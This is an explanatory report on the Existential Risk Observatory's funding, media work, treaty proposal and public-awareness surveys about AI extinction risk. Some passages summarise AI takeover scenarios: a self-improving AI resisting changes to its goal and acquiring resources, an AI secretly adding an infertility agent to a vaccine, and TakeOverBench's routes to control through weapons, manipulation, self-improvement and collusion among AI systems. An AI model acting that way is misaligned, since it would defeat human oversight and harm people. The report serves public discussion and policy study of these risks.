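# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant to the Existential Risk Observatory, and the Observatory's work on public awareness of AI risk

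## The organisation, the fund and the 2022 grant

The Existential Risk Observatory is a small non-profit foundation in Amsterdam that tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing the public debate. Most of its work concerns artificial intelligence. Otto Barten, a physicist and sustainable-energy engineer by training, founded the Observatory in May 2021 and leads it. In the first half of 2022 it received $44,000 from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype. The money came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises the evaluation of grant applications for Tallinn and a few other donors.

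An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Standard examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and an AI system that escapes human control. *Existential Risk Observatory*, the organisation's listing on Idealist, a jobs site for non-profits, states that the risk of extinction has risen from almost zero to about one in six over the next hundred years. That number comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, but his estimate covers existential catastrophe in general, including outcomes that some people survive, so the Observatory's wording is starker than his.

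Barten's background is in climate and energy. According to his biography on the OECD's AI policy site, he started the Observatory after concluding that existential risks were even more important than climate change.

### The founding argument

The Existential Risk Observatory explained its reasoning in a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The founders wrote that researchers on existential risk understandably put their research first, so explaining the subject to the public was nobody's main job, and most people had never heard of the idea. They knew of no other organisation that specialised in bringing it into public debate.

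The founders expected wider awareness to lead more people to want to work on the problem, bring in more money, and prompt more institutes to take it up. They also expected existential risk to gain priority, even among people who already knew about it. A minister who understands a danger may still do nothing if no voters ask about it. Lastly, they expected the field to draw in a more diverse set of people, which they thought would make humanity's response more robust.

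The founders' claim that public communication was neglected was easy to check in 2021. The rest of their argument was a prediction, which they stated as a belief, without evidence that awareness of a remote danger leads to careers, budgets or laws. They acknowledged that very little research existed on how to communicate these ideas, and they planned to do some themselves and use the results to guide their outreach.

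Some people who worry about extinction do not want the public to hear more about it. The founders listed the side effects that others in the field might fear: panic, depression, passivity, politicisation, and the crowding out of other important topics. They replied that public discussion had already put these fears to the test, since there were already books on existential risk and articles about it in *The Guardian*, *The Economist* and *The New Yorker*. They had looked at the responses on social media and found none of these effects to any significant extent.

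That was a sensible but weak first check. Replies to an article might reveal panic, but they are unlikely to reveal politicisation, which can take years and requires parties to discover that a subject divides their voters. Replies also cannot show which other story an editor dropped to make room. And a quiet response to occasional articles is weak evidence about the effects of a campaign to publish many more.

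The founders separately addressed information hazards, true information that does harm when it spreads, such as a recipe for a pathogen. They had consulted researchers at leading organisations in the field and studied how those organisations wrote for major publications, and they meant to do the same. They would point to the weakness in the system that needed fixing, without giving technical details of a particular risk.

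They preferred newspapers and magazines to social media for a similar reason. They feared having to make their message more sensational than they wanted on social media, while a newspaper article leaves room for a careful one. Appearing in the established press also makes a story more credible.

### The first target

The Observatory initially planned to count the articles in major Dutch news outlets that used the words "existential risk" in a relevant context, and aimed to raise the rate by at least 25% by the end of the first quarter of 2022. It chose the Netherlands because the founders had their contacts there. If the approach worked, they would copy it to countries where it could do more good, or help others do so.

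The work plan included a literature study, a website, an online conference on 7 and 8 October 2021, articles in leading traditional media, and approaches to at least five organisations outside the field. The foundation had three board members, one of whom worked at a large Dutch publishing house, and four other team members. It was looking for a full-time intern and a freelance press officer with good contacts in Dutch public debate.

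Whether the Observatory met its target is unknown. It appears never to have published a result, and its founding post gave no baseline. If the baseline had been eight uses of the phrase a quarter across Dutch outlets (an invented figure), two extra articles would have been enough. Crediting a rise to the Observatory would also have required a comparison, since newspapers might have taken up the subject anyway. The measure counts what editors print, not what readers take in, which the Observatory later tried to measure with surveys.

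The Observatory was initially self-funded. Its founders said they would welcome outside money when they began scaling up, which they expected to do in the second quarter of 2022. SFF's grant round was in the first half of that year.

### How SFF divides a donor's money

SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications and has independent assessors evaluate them, and donors use the results to decide where to give. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Tallinn had funded. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, set SFF up with Tallinn's support and helped develop its method for dividing money, the S-Process (the S stands for "simulation").

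The assessors in an S-Process round are called recommenders. Each recommender gives every application a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how many dollars the applicant has already received. The curve normally slopes downwards because an organisation spends its first money on what it needs most. The recommenders then discuss the applications and revise their curves as they change their minds.

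The funder draws his own curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values leaving the next dollar to each person's judgement. These determine how much of the budget each recommender directs. Software then combines the two sets of curves, allocating each recommender's share in small steps to whichever application that recommender sees the most value in giving the next dollar. Because no money has been paid out yet, the funder and recommenders can rerun the allocation under many different weightings and see what changes.

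In an invented example, a funder has $100,000 and two recommenders, Anna and Bram. He lets Anna direct $60,000 and Bram $40,000. A laboratory and a newspaper project have applied.

Anna values the laboratory's first dollar at 10 points, falling in a straight line to zero at $100,000, and sees no value in the newspaper project at all. Bram values the newspaper project's first dollar at 8 points, falling to zero at $40,000. He gives the laboratory 6 points, falling to zero at $120,000. They take turns of $10,000, with Anna first. All her turns go to the laboratory. Bram's go as follows:

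| Bram's turn | Newspaper project has | Its next dollar is worth | Laboratory has | Its next dollar is worth | Bram funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | 8 | $10,000 | 5.5 | Newspaper project |
| 2 | $10,000 | 6 | $20,000 | 5 | Newspaper project |
| 3 | $20,000 | 4 | $30,000 | 4.5 | Laboratory |
| 4 | $20,000 | 4 | $50,000 | 3.5 | Newspaper project |

Bram has now used up his share. Anna puts her last $20,000 into the laboratory, which ends with $70,000, while the newspaper project ends with $30,000. The newspaper project got money even though Anna thought it worthless. If both had needed to agree, it would have got nothing. The result also depends on how much the funder trusts each of them. If he had let Bram allocate only $20,000 and Anna $80,000, the newspaper project would have ended with $20,000.

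In its announcement of the 2022 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) said that its process generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over projects that please everyone, and warned that the resulting list does not represent the group's average opinion. In this round, the funder could also adjust the amounts at the end, and he remained free to make grants that the process as a whole had not endorsed.

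A grant from SFF is therefore poor evidence of what a panel thought. The most likely explanation for the Observatory's grant is that at least one recommender rated it well, but Tallinn could have changed the figure himself.

### The $44,000

Five recommenders took part in the round, which SFF labels 2022-H1, and Jaan Tallinn was the only funder. The one-line entry for the Observatory lists $44,000 for general support. The Observatory may spend this money on any of its work, so only the Observatory can link the grant to a particular article, event or survey.

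SFF marked some grants in its list for the round with a dagger or an asterisk, but the Observatory's has neither. The dagger marks a speculation grant, which some applicants receive before the round is complete. Nine recipients had one. Only the Earth Law Center has an asterisk, which means that a recommender wished to disown the grant publicly. No recommender objected to the Observatory's grant strongly enough to do so, though some may have had private doubts.

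The list for the round has 32 grants, which total $8,723,000 counting the speculation grant wherever it was the larger sum. The Observatory's grant is 0.5% of that total and the 25th largest, far below the median of $206,000. The largest, $1,274,000, went to Redwood Research, a technical AI safety laboratory. The Observatory ranks just below the Sentience Institute, which received $50,000, and just above the organisers of a 2022 conference on AI and ethics, who received $38,000. SFF described the list as "most" of the round's recommendations, so the Observatory's true share may be slightly lower.

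There is no public record of why Tallinn gave the money or why he gave this amount. SFF published no reasons for individual grants. Recommenders were free to publish their own inputs, but none appears to have explained this grant. The S-Process could have produced a sum as small as $44,000 for several reasons. The Observatory may have asked for little, or, as a year-old organisation, it may not have been able to use much more. A single recommender with a small share of the budget may have supported it, or several may have mildly favoured it.

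### The later record

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's full list of grants, from its first rounds through the main round of 2026, shows no other award to the Observatory. SFF has not yet listed results for the three themed rounds it also announced for 2026. It does not publish applications, so the list does not show whether the Observatory was rejected in other rounds or did not apply.

Money for public campaigning on AI grew in the meantime. In the 2026 main round, PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI systems, received $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Together the two awards are 34 times the Observatory's grant. A Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI, receives the money.

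Part of that difference reflects the size of the rounds. SFF expects the 2026 main round to distribute $63.64 million, about seven times the listed total for 2022-H1. PauseAI Global received 2.4% of its round, still almost five times the Observatory's 0.5%. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism received $807,000 from Tallinn in the same round. SFF's donors do spend on public debate, so a reluctance to fund it does not explain the Observatory's absence from the later lists.

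### Other funders and the runway

In November 2024 Barten appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum and called the Observatory "heavily funding constrained". He said that three established funders, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and ICFG, had supported it, but "only for relatively modest amounts", and that its money would last about five months.

The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants, many of them to individuals, for work that bears on humanity's long-term prospects. It awarded the Observatory $24,484 in December 2023, according to its payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. Unlike Tallinn's grant, which had no stated purpose, this one was for events on existential risk from AI that would bring experts such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell together with politicians and journalists to "inform and influence policymaking". Going by Barten's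 later estimate, the grant would pay for roughly one such event.

The fund accepted 19% of the applications it received in those eleven months, and its bar for funding had peaked around September 2023, when it was short of cash. The Observatory's grant was small by the fund's standards. The fund paid out 141 grants worth $5.36 million in the period, an average of about $38,000. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety for a general audience, received $121,575.

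Zhang and colleagues explained their reasons for the Miles grant at some length, but gave none for the Observatory's beyond the statement of purpose. They did say that the fund generally leans towards making a grant when one manager is very excited and the others are neutral. The S-Process is similar, so neither award required a whole committee to believe that informing the public about extinction risk is a good use of money.

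ICFG, the International Center for Future Generations, appears to be the think tank now called Center for Future Generations (2024). The think tank's Dutch public-benefit filing lists its aims as combating climate change and biodiversity loss and managing the risks of advanced technologies, including AI. The Observatory's work would fit the last aim. The amount and date of ICFG's funding are unknown.

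The two grants of known size total $68,484, or less than $20,000 a year over the three and a half years between the founding and Barten's appeal. That is well short of one full-time salary in Amsterdam. ICFG's contribution, the founders' own money and perhaps smaller gifts must have covered the rest. Only the Observatory's accounts could show how much came from each source, and it does not seem to have published any.

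Tallinn has also spoken at the Observatory's debates, according to Barten, who by November 2024 was listing him alongside Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. There is no record of further money from him, and no grant from any other funder has come to light for 2025 or 2026. Five months from the date of the appeal would have taken the Observatory to about April 2025, and it is unclear how it has funded itself since then.

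## Articles, debates and policy proposals

The Observatory at first chose the established press over social media to keep its message careful and credible. By November 2024 Barten was giving a more political reason for the work. He wrote that laws that would reduce the risk fail largely because so few people see the problem. At that time, about 15% of Americans named AI, unprompted, as a likely cause of human extinction. That share had more than doubled by late 2026, according to his post *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

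His example of a failed law, the California AI safety bill SB-1047, is awkward because enough politicians had seen the problem for the legislature to pass it before the governor vetoed it. More public concern might have swayed the governor, though nobody can tell.

According to Barten, articles make ordinary readers aware of the danger, debates reach the journalists and politicians who influence public opinion, and policy papers give those politicians specific proposals to support.

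### The articles

The Observatory placed its first articles in two Dutch newspapers in 2021, one in *De Telegraaf*, the country's largest newspaper, and one in *Het Parool*, an Amsterdam daily. Contrary to the account above, it did publish a result for its first target. In a January 2022 post, *Existential Risk Observatory: results and 2022 targets*, it counted seven other articles on existential risk and AI in the national print press that year. Its own two raised the total by 29%, against a target of 25%. Because the Observatory placed both articles itself, the rise does not show that editors had taken up the subject on their own.

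Between February 2023 and November 2024, Barten wrote or co-wrote four opinion articles for the American magazine TIME. He wrote the first, *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever* (Barten and Yampolskiy, 2023), with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. They were writing just after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had startled reporters by threatening users and declaring its love for them. They asked what would happen if researchers built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any cognitive task at human level.

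They argued that AI research is one of those tasks, so an AGI could improve itself, and each better version could build a better one. Nobody knows how to change such a system's goal, and the system would resist any attempt because a new goal would interfere with its current one. It would also try to acquire resources, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them. In their example, an AI asked for a universal vaccine works out that a virus mutates less when there are fewer people to infect, so it adds an ingredient to the vaccine that causes infertility.

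Barten and Yampolskiy assert that a self-improving AI would have a fixed goal and defend it, but they do not show that the usual ways of training AI produce a system with such a goal. They cite a survey in which nearly half of 731 AI researchers put the chance of an "extremely negative outcome" from human-level AI at 10% or more. This is evidence that experts are worried, but not that disaster would happen in this particular way.

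The first article made modest requests: more researchers than the roughly 100 then working on the problem, serious consideration of international regulation, and more openness with the public. Five months later, in *An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction*, Barten and Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, called for a halt to development. The third article, *How to Hit Pause on AI* (May 2024), argued that AI is easier to stop than many people think. The fourth scaled this back to a pause that would begin only under certain conditions.

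Barten counted these four and around 20 other media items in the two years to November 2024. The smaller items probably include a January 2023 post on the OECD's AI policy blog. He does not seem to have published a newer total. TIME's page for Barten still listed the same four articles in August 2026. The latest known newspaper piece is from May 2025, when the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong paper, published his argument that trade talks between the United States and China should help bring about an AI safety treaty. Since then, his posts on the Effective Altruism Forum have been mostly for specialists, on subjects such as whether AI favours attackers or defenders.

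### Debates before the summits

By November 2024 the Observatory had held four debates, which brought together well-known people who worry about extinction, members of parliament, and journalists from outlets such as TIME and *The Economist*. Barten listed Bengio, Russell, Tallinn and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark among those worried about extinction, but did not name the politicians or journalists.

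Two of the events accompanied the international AI summits that governments began holding in 2023. On 24 October 2023, a week before the summit at Bletchley Park in England, the Observatory announced talks with Russell "and many others". On 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, it announced talks with Bengio. Barten listed the second location as "Korea/remote", which suggests that at least some people took part online. He planned another event for the Paris summit in February 2025, but it is unclear whether it took place, and no debate from 2026 is known.

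Barten wrote that the events had helped to turn the summits' narratives towards existential risk. He offered no evidence for this, and there is reason for caution because the host of the first summit, the British prime minister, was worried well before the Observatory's speakers arrived. In July 2023 Barten and Meindertsma had themselves pointed out that the prime minister was already echoing warnings of extinction and putting £100 million into AI safety research.

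### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Barten proposed the treaty in TIME on 15 November 2024, ten days after Donald Trump's election, and suggested that Trump might be the person to bring it about. He first described the weaknesses of two alternatives, beginning with alignment, the attempt to make very capable AI act according to human values. He wrote that alignment research was moving more slowly than AI itself, that nobody had settled whose values to use, and that one friendly AI would not necessarily stop an unfriendly one.

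The second answer was an immediate worldwide pause. Many people found that politically unpalatable, since AGI might be far off and AI could do a lot of good in the meantime. But waiting was also dangerous, because one more breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 invention behind modern language models, might make it possible to train AGI within a few months. So Barten wanted states to agree in advance on when they would stop. He took the idea from the "if-then commitments" that Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others had recommended in the journal *Science*.

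Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, turned the proposal into a list of provisions. The treaty would work roughly like this:

1. Government AI safety institutes set a compute threshold, an amount of calculation used in training above which a model needs oversight.
2. The institutes or other public bodies test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors can check the developer's security and risk management.
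3. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states that signed make sure its development pauses. The risk may be loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use.
4. States verify compliance by tracking chip sales, looking for data centres and unusual power use, and inspecting sites. Cloud companies identify their customers and report how much compute they use.

The signatories would need to include the United States and China, and the rules would ideally cover military AI too. Some rival proposals let an international laboratory continue above the limit, but Scholefield and colleagues do not.

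Crossing the compute threshold only triggers an examination of the model. The pause depends on the institutes' verdict, which is the vaguest part of the proposal. When Barten reposted his article on the Effective Altruism Forum, as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a reader objected to TIME's original headline, *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, calling it clickbait to promise a solution and then leave the crucial details to the institutes. Barten changed the title and replied that the Observatory was outlining a solution and that others had to fill in a lot, "including the crucial question of when to pause".

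Leaving a technical limit to experts is reasonable if they can measure what it limits. Barten suggested that developers might continue with a general-purpose system if they could show a regulator that the risk of losing control of it was below, for example, 0.002% a year (one in 50,000), which he described as the level society accepts for nuclear reactors. But Scholefield and colleagues concede that the science of testing AI models is immature and that tests cannot certify a model as safe, so no developer could use them to demonstrate a risk that low. An institute would have to either insist on the figure, and in effect ban everything above the threshold, or accept weaker evidence, which would make the figure meaningless.

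The limit also looks less strict when many models are running. With fifty models, each at the limit and independent of the others, the chance of losing control of at least one would be about 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% over a century.

Barten supports the institutes because they have the expertise and, as public bodies, are independent of the companies. But they depend on the governments that fund them, and those governments may be in a race. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the institutes would have to recognise one another's results. China would then be relying on an American institute's results for American models. Barten's article lists China among the countries with an institute, but according to the later paper, China has no official national institute and five Chinese institutions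 share the work.

### Whether rivals would comply

Even with an agreed trigger, a state might cheat. The central problem in *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten*, a 2025 London Futurists podcast episode, is that many parties would have strong commercial or military reasons to break the rules, and cheating might be hard to detect. Barten argued in TIME that once the most powerful countries had signed, it would be in their interest to check on each other. That explains why Washington would want inspectors in China, but not why either government would let inspectors in or stop when told to.

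It also assumes that inspectors could find what they were looking for. The Observatory later studied whether they could. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international agreements. It divides enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations on monitored chips, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. For each task, it examines what happens as dangerous AI requires less and less hardware.

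Monitored chips are the easiest to control, because inspectors can cut power to the whole site as a last resort. New chips are manageable because so few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced lithography machines that chip factories need. Enforcement fails first with hidden chips. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, but smaller ones start to look like ordinary buildings. The research group Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific data centres, though it has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them.

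Barten concludes in a summary of the paper, *Is a pause enforceable?*, that a pause looks enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than roughly 10,000 H100s or their equivalent. Concealment could raise that number.

This is less reassuring given the limits that other campaigners want. Under the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation would start at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a site with 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ in about a month. A data centre on the edge of what satellites can reliably find could therefore exceed any of those limits, and inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and whistleblowers to catch it.

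Koopmanschap and Barten considered only specialised AI chips and technical feasibility, leaving aside law, commerce and national sovereignty. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover the reasons the United States or China might refuse to sign. A reader of the summary pointed out that some advocates of a pause would still allow people to use existing models, so some chips would be running legitimately and inspectors would have to work out what they were being used for.

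In 2024, Barten proposed a conditional pause partly because it was more palatable than an unconditional one. He has since written that he would happily support an unconditional pause too, but that there is no appetite for either.

### Benchmarks and takeover scenarios

The treaty leaves open how close is too close, and the Observatory's other recent research bears on that question. In January 2026 the Observatory and PauseAI launched a website that collects AI systems' scores on tests of dangerous abilities. The launch post, *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, takes its list of nine such abilities from a 2023 paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The nine include cyber-offence, manipulation, long-term planning and AI development.

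TakeOverBench links these abilities to four ways in which AI might seize control: through weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and manipulation, self-improvement, or collusion among several AI systems in powerful positions. The weapons scenario requires seven abilities, while self-improvement requires only skill at AI development. Its makers acknowledge that scores may not closely match real abilities and that experts disagree about which scenarios are likely.

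Barten has said that a score of 100% on the charts would not mean an AI takeover, because nobody knows what level of ability would make one possible. The site can show that AI is becoming more capable in worrying areas, but an institute could not use it to decide when to halt development.

One worry about the site was that companies would train their models to do well on the tests it tracks, making the models more dangerous. Barten replied that companies mostly pursue profitable abilities, which they already train for, and that skill with bioweapons isn't profitable. The site also creates no tests of its own, so companies could train for the existing ones without it. This last point seems right, and it makes the added danger small.

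Barten has also argued that much of the effort spent on testing AI should have gone elsewhere, since awareness and political support decide whether regulation passes. That may be true of getting a treaty signed, but this treaty would depend on good tests once it was in place.

A second project examines the prior question of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The Observatory's partners are MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn co-founded. The three organisations' *Solving the Right Problem* describes the first stage as a systematic review of published accounts of how this could happen. The team has preregistered its protocol and is asking other researchers for documents it has missed.

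Barten explained why in a spring 2026 call for collaborators, *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment*. Researchers who agree that AI could cause extinction disagree widely about how, he wrote, so they often talk past one another. Some expect an AI to improve itself and take over, while others expect people to lose their influence gradually as AI does more of the work of running society. He thought policymakers and the public were even more confused, and that the confusion was doing real damage.

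The Observatory's first TIME article described only the scenario of a self-improving AI. The treaty also fits that scenario best, because it would stop training before a system becomes too capable. It would do much less to prevent people from gradually losing influence to systems already in use. If the review finds that many researchers take this gradual scenario seriously, the Observatory may need a second policy alongside the treaty.

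### What $44,000 could buy

In his 2024 appeal for donations, Barten put prices on the Observatory's work. About $35,000 would pay for roughly two articles in leading media and ten supporting ones, around $20,000 for a debate, including the venue, travel and staff time, and around $18,000 for a policy paper. At those prices, a sum the size of the SFF grant could have gone on any of the following:

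| Purchase | Cost | Left from $44,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading and ten supporting articles | $35,000 | $9,000 |
| Two debates | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| One debate and one policy paper | $38,000 | $6,000 |
| Two policy papers | $36,000 | $8,000 |

These sums are only an illustration, because the grant came more than two years before Barten gave his prices and there is no public record of how the Observatory spent the money.

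The price for articles seems to be the cost of a year's media work at the Observatory's earlier pace, since it covers two leading and ten supporting pieces, half of what Barten counted over two years. He warned that he could not cleanly separate the cost of media work from the Observatory's other costs. A donation also cannot guarantee an article in TIME, because an editor has to accept it, and Barten had no new article there in the 21 months after his appeal.

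At the same prices, the four TIME articles, the 20 or so other items and the four debates would have cost about $150,000. That is more than twice the two grants of known size combined, so either the Observatory had substantial other income or people worked for less than those prices.

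## Surveys of awareness and of the effect of media items

Since December 2022 the Observatory has run surveys on what the public thinks about AI and extinction, and whether articles like its own change those views. One measure, awareness, is the share of people who, without a prompt, name AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. The other, the conversion rate, is the share who name AI, or rank it higher, after reading one article or watching one video. Awareness can rise for other reasons, such as a new chatbot or a film, so only the conversion rate is direct evidence of an article's effect.

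### How many people name AI

Participants list three events they believe could cause human extinction within a century, the most probable first. The Observatory counts people as aware if they list AI or something close to it. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" does not. The Observatory finds participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. The main series covers adults in the United States who speak fluent English.

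The Existential Risk Observatory published the newest result, 34%, in a post in the summer of 2026. According to that post, the previous result, 24%, dates from December 2025.

| Survey | Share naming AI | Americans surveyed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | about 350 | 3 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | 350 | 3 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | 300 | 4 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | 300 | 5 points |
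| Summer 2026 | 34% | 300 | 5 points |

These 95% margins cover only chance differences in who took part. The rise over the whole period is far too large to be due to chance, but the three-point rise between April 2023 and April 2024 could easily be due to chance. The ten-point rise in 2026 is probably real, though its true size could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points.

Barten suspects that awareness is now growing about as fast as it did after the launch of ChatGPT. This is consistent with the figures, which show awareness rising by a little over one point a month in both periods and by less than half a point a month in between. He thinks the recent rise may be due to faster progress in AI and heavy media coverage of what he calls the "rogue AI summer", and does not credit the Observatory's own articles.

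In a 2023 summary of the first two rounds, the Existential Risk Observatory described the rise from 6.9% to 12.3% as growth of 178%. The growth was 78%, because 12.3 is 178% of 6.9.

The posts on the series give the sample as 300 Americans, which cannot be right for the first two rounds. The second had 350 participants, and the first had 500, some of them Dutch. The first round's figure of 6.9% probably excludes the Dutch participants. Seven of the ten media items in that round were in English, and with 50 participants for each item that makes 350 people. No whole number of people out of 500 gives 6.9%, but 24 out of 350 does. The US figures therefore look roughly comparable across rounds.

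In the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Barten called the method rough, because some participants do not take the questions seriously and others contradict themselves. He did not think 24% was "a very meaningful number" by itself, and he repeated the warning for 34%. He was more confident that awareness was rising.

A British comparison suggests that he is right to be cautious about the level. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) put almost the same open question to 1,452 adults for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. They also used Prolific, but weighted the answers to match the British population by age, education, vote and other characteristics. They estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. The Observatory's figure for Britain, apparently from about the same time, was 19%, according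 to PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*.

Weighting does not obviously explain the gap. Elsey and Moss found no clear link between education and naming AI, and the voters most likely to name it were those of Reform, a right-wing party. Prolific's users lean left, so weighting should if anything have raised the British figure. The Observatory's looser coding may explain some of the difference, since it had a rule for counting "computers" as AI and Elsey and Moss did not. A consistent bias of this kind would have little effect on the American trend, but it would make any single percentage unreliable.

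There are only two figures for the Netherlands. According to Elsey and Moss, 11% of Dutch participants in the Observatory's first round named AI, compared with 7% of Americans. PauseAI lists a later Dutch figure of 19%. If the first round had about 150 Dutch participants, 50 for each of the three Dutch articles, the 11% has a margin of error of about five points. The Dutch may have started out more aware than the Americans, but the samples are too small to be sure.

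### What "aware" leaves out

The open question has an advantage over a list of options because it does not suggest AI as a danger. But it measures which dangers come to mind first, and a person can know the argument about AI and still consider three other dangers more likely. One reader was surprised when Barten said that over 90% of participants had named neither AI nor robots, having assumed that most people had at least heard of *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*.

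Barten accepts that the limit of three answers could hide some awareness, but doubts that it matters much because few people have three other serious worries about extinction. There is some reason to disagree, since about 90% of participants in the British survey gave all three answers, most often climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Elsey and Moss suggest that Reform voters may have named AI more often simply because they were less likely to use one of their answers on climate change.

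People are much more likely to choose AI as a possible cause of human extinction when a pollster mentions it. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 17% of Britons picked it from a list, almost twice the share who named it unprompted a year later. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may find the danger plausible only once someone else raises it, or may worry about sounding silly if they bring it up themselves.

Questions about concern produce even higher percentages. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) found that 41% of 1,509 American adults were very or extremely concerned about AI dominating humans. Four months later, the Observatory counted 24% as aware. These results are compatible because it is much easier to worry about a danger when asked about it than to think of it unprompted.

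### One article or one video

Alexia Georgiadis ran the Observatory's first study of media items in December 2022. Barten summarised it under his forum name, Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*. The study consisted of ten surveys, each testing a different item on 50 American or Dutch participants. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading an article or watching a video.

The videos included one by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's warnings. The articles included pieces from *Vox* and *The Washington Post*, one from the Dutch newspaper *AD*, and two from *Trouw*.

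Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants (40% on average) named AI for the first time or moved it up their list. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The summary pools the two countries, so it gives no separate conversion rate for Dutch readers.

The second study, in April 2023, tested seven media items on 350 Americans. An article in *The Economist* had the highest conversion rate, 52%. Items from CNBC and CNN and a TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI pessimist, each reached 48%, while a Fox News article and a Fox News video each reached about 30%. The study also tested Barten and Yampolskiy's first TIME article, which raised the average estimate of the likelihood of extinction by about 4 percentage points. This tied with the Fox News article for the smallest gain, compared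 with 11 points for Yudkowsky's article.

The Observatory concluded that items from trusted outlets work better. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and TIME, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News surveys. But the items also differed in content. The Fox News video was about the White House's response to concerns over AI, which is a weaker warning than an article explaining how AI might go rogue. To isolate the effect of trust, the Observatory would have had to show the same text under different outlets' names.

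The samples are also too small to support a ranking. If 20 out of 50 people change their answer, the rate is 40%, and the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 14 points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 54%. In a sample of 50, results of 52% and 48% differ by only two people. Even the widest gap among the seven results, the 22 points between *The Economist* and Fox News, has a margin of error of about 19 points.

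The CNN segment stands out in the first study, with a score of 64% that is hard to attribute to chance if the typical rate is 40%. Forum readers also noted that it was especially effective, and one credited Hawking's reputation. Another pointed out that most of the segment is an interview with the documentary maker James Barrat, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had not been unusually effective.

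### How far to trust the conversion rate

When a reader asked whether a sample of 300 people was enough, the Observatory replied that a small sample can reveal a large change, such as a rise in awareness from 5% to 50%. The average conversion rate in the first study is large enough to detect with 500 participants, since the margin of error is only about four points. The main problem is that neither study had a control group, which a larger sample would not fix.

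Participants who answer a question, read that AI could kill everyone, and answer the same question again minutes later can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Even those who found the article ridiculous now have AI in mind. Some people would also change their answers without reading anything, and a control group given an unrelated article would have shown how many.

Campaigners still use this before-and-after design. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard event about Soares's own book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People new to AI risk changed their views most. They had the most room to change, but they had also just spent an evening hearing one view of the subject.

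Another objection is that the conversion rate counts upward moves and ignores downward ones. The effect on the early surveys is limited, because only people who named AI beforehand could drop it or move it down, and they were about 8% of participants in the first study. Even if all of them had moved AI down, the net rate would have been 32% instead of 40%.

Barten has also described the rate as the share of readers who "newly connect" AI to human extinction, but it includes people who had already named AI and only moved it from third place to first. By the same arithmetic, they too can have been no more than about 8% of the first sample. Both problems would be much larger in a new study, because a third of Americans now name AI at the start.

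The Observatory did not weight its samples. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and well educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. If such people trust CNN more and Fox News less than other Americans do, the sample could have produced part of the pattern that the Observatory attributed to trustworthy outlets.

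Better evidence that articles have some effect comes from an Oxford master's dissertation by Johanna, who randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles on AI risk: a frightening one, a hopeful one and a mixture of the two. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% rated the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. Johanna advised caution because the dissertation's many tests were not based on firm hypotheses.

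Those results cannot be converted into the Observatory's measure, but they support its basic claim that a single article can make people more worried about AI. They also suggest that few readers become firmly convinced.

### Whether the effect lasts
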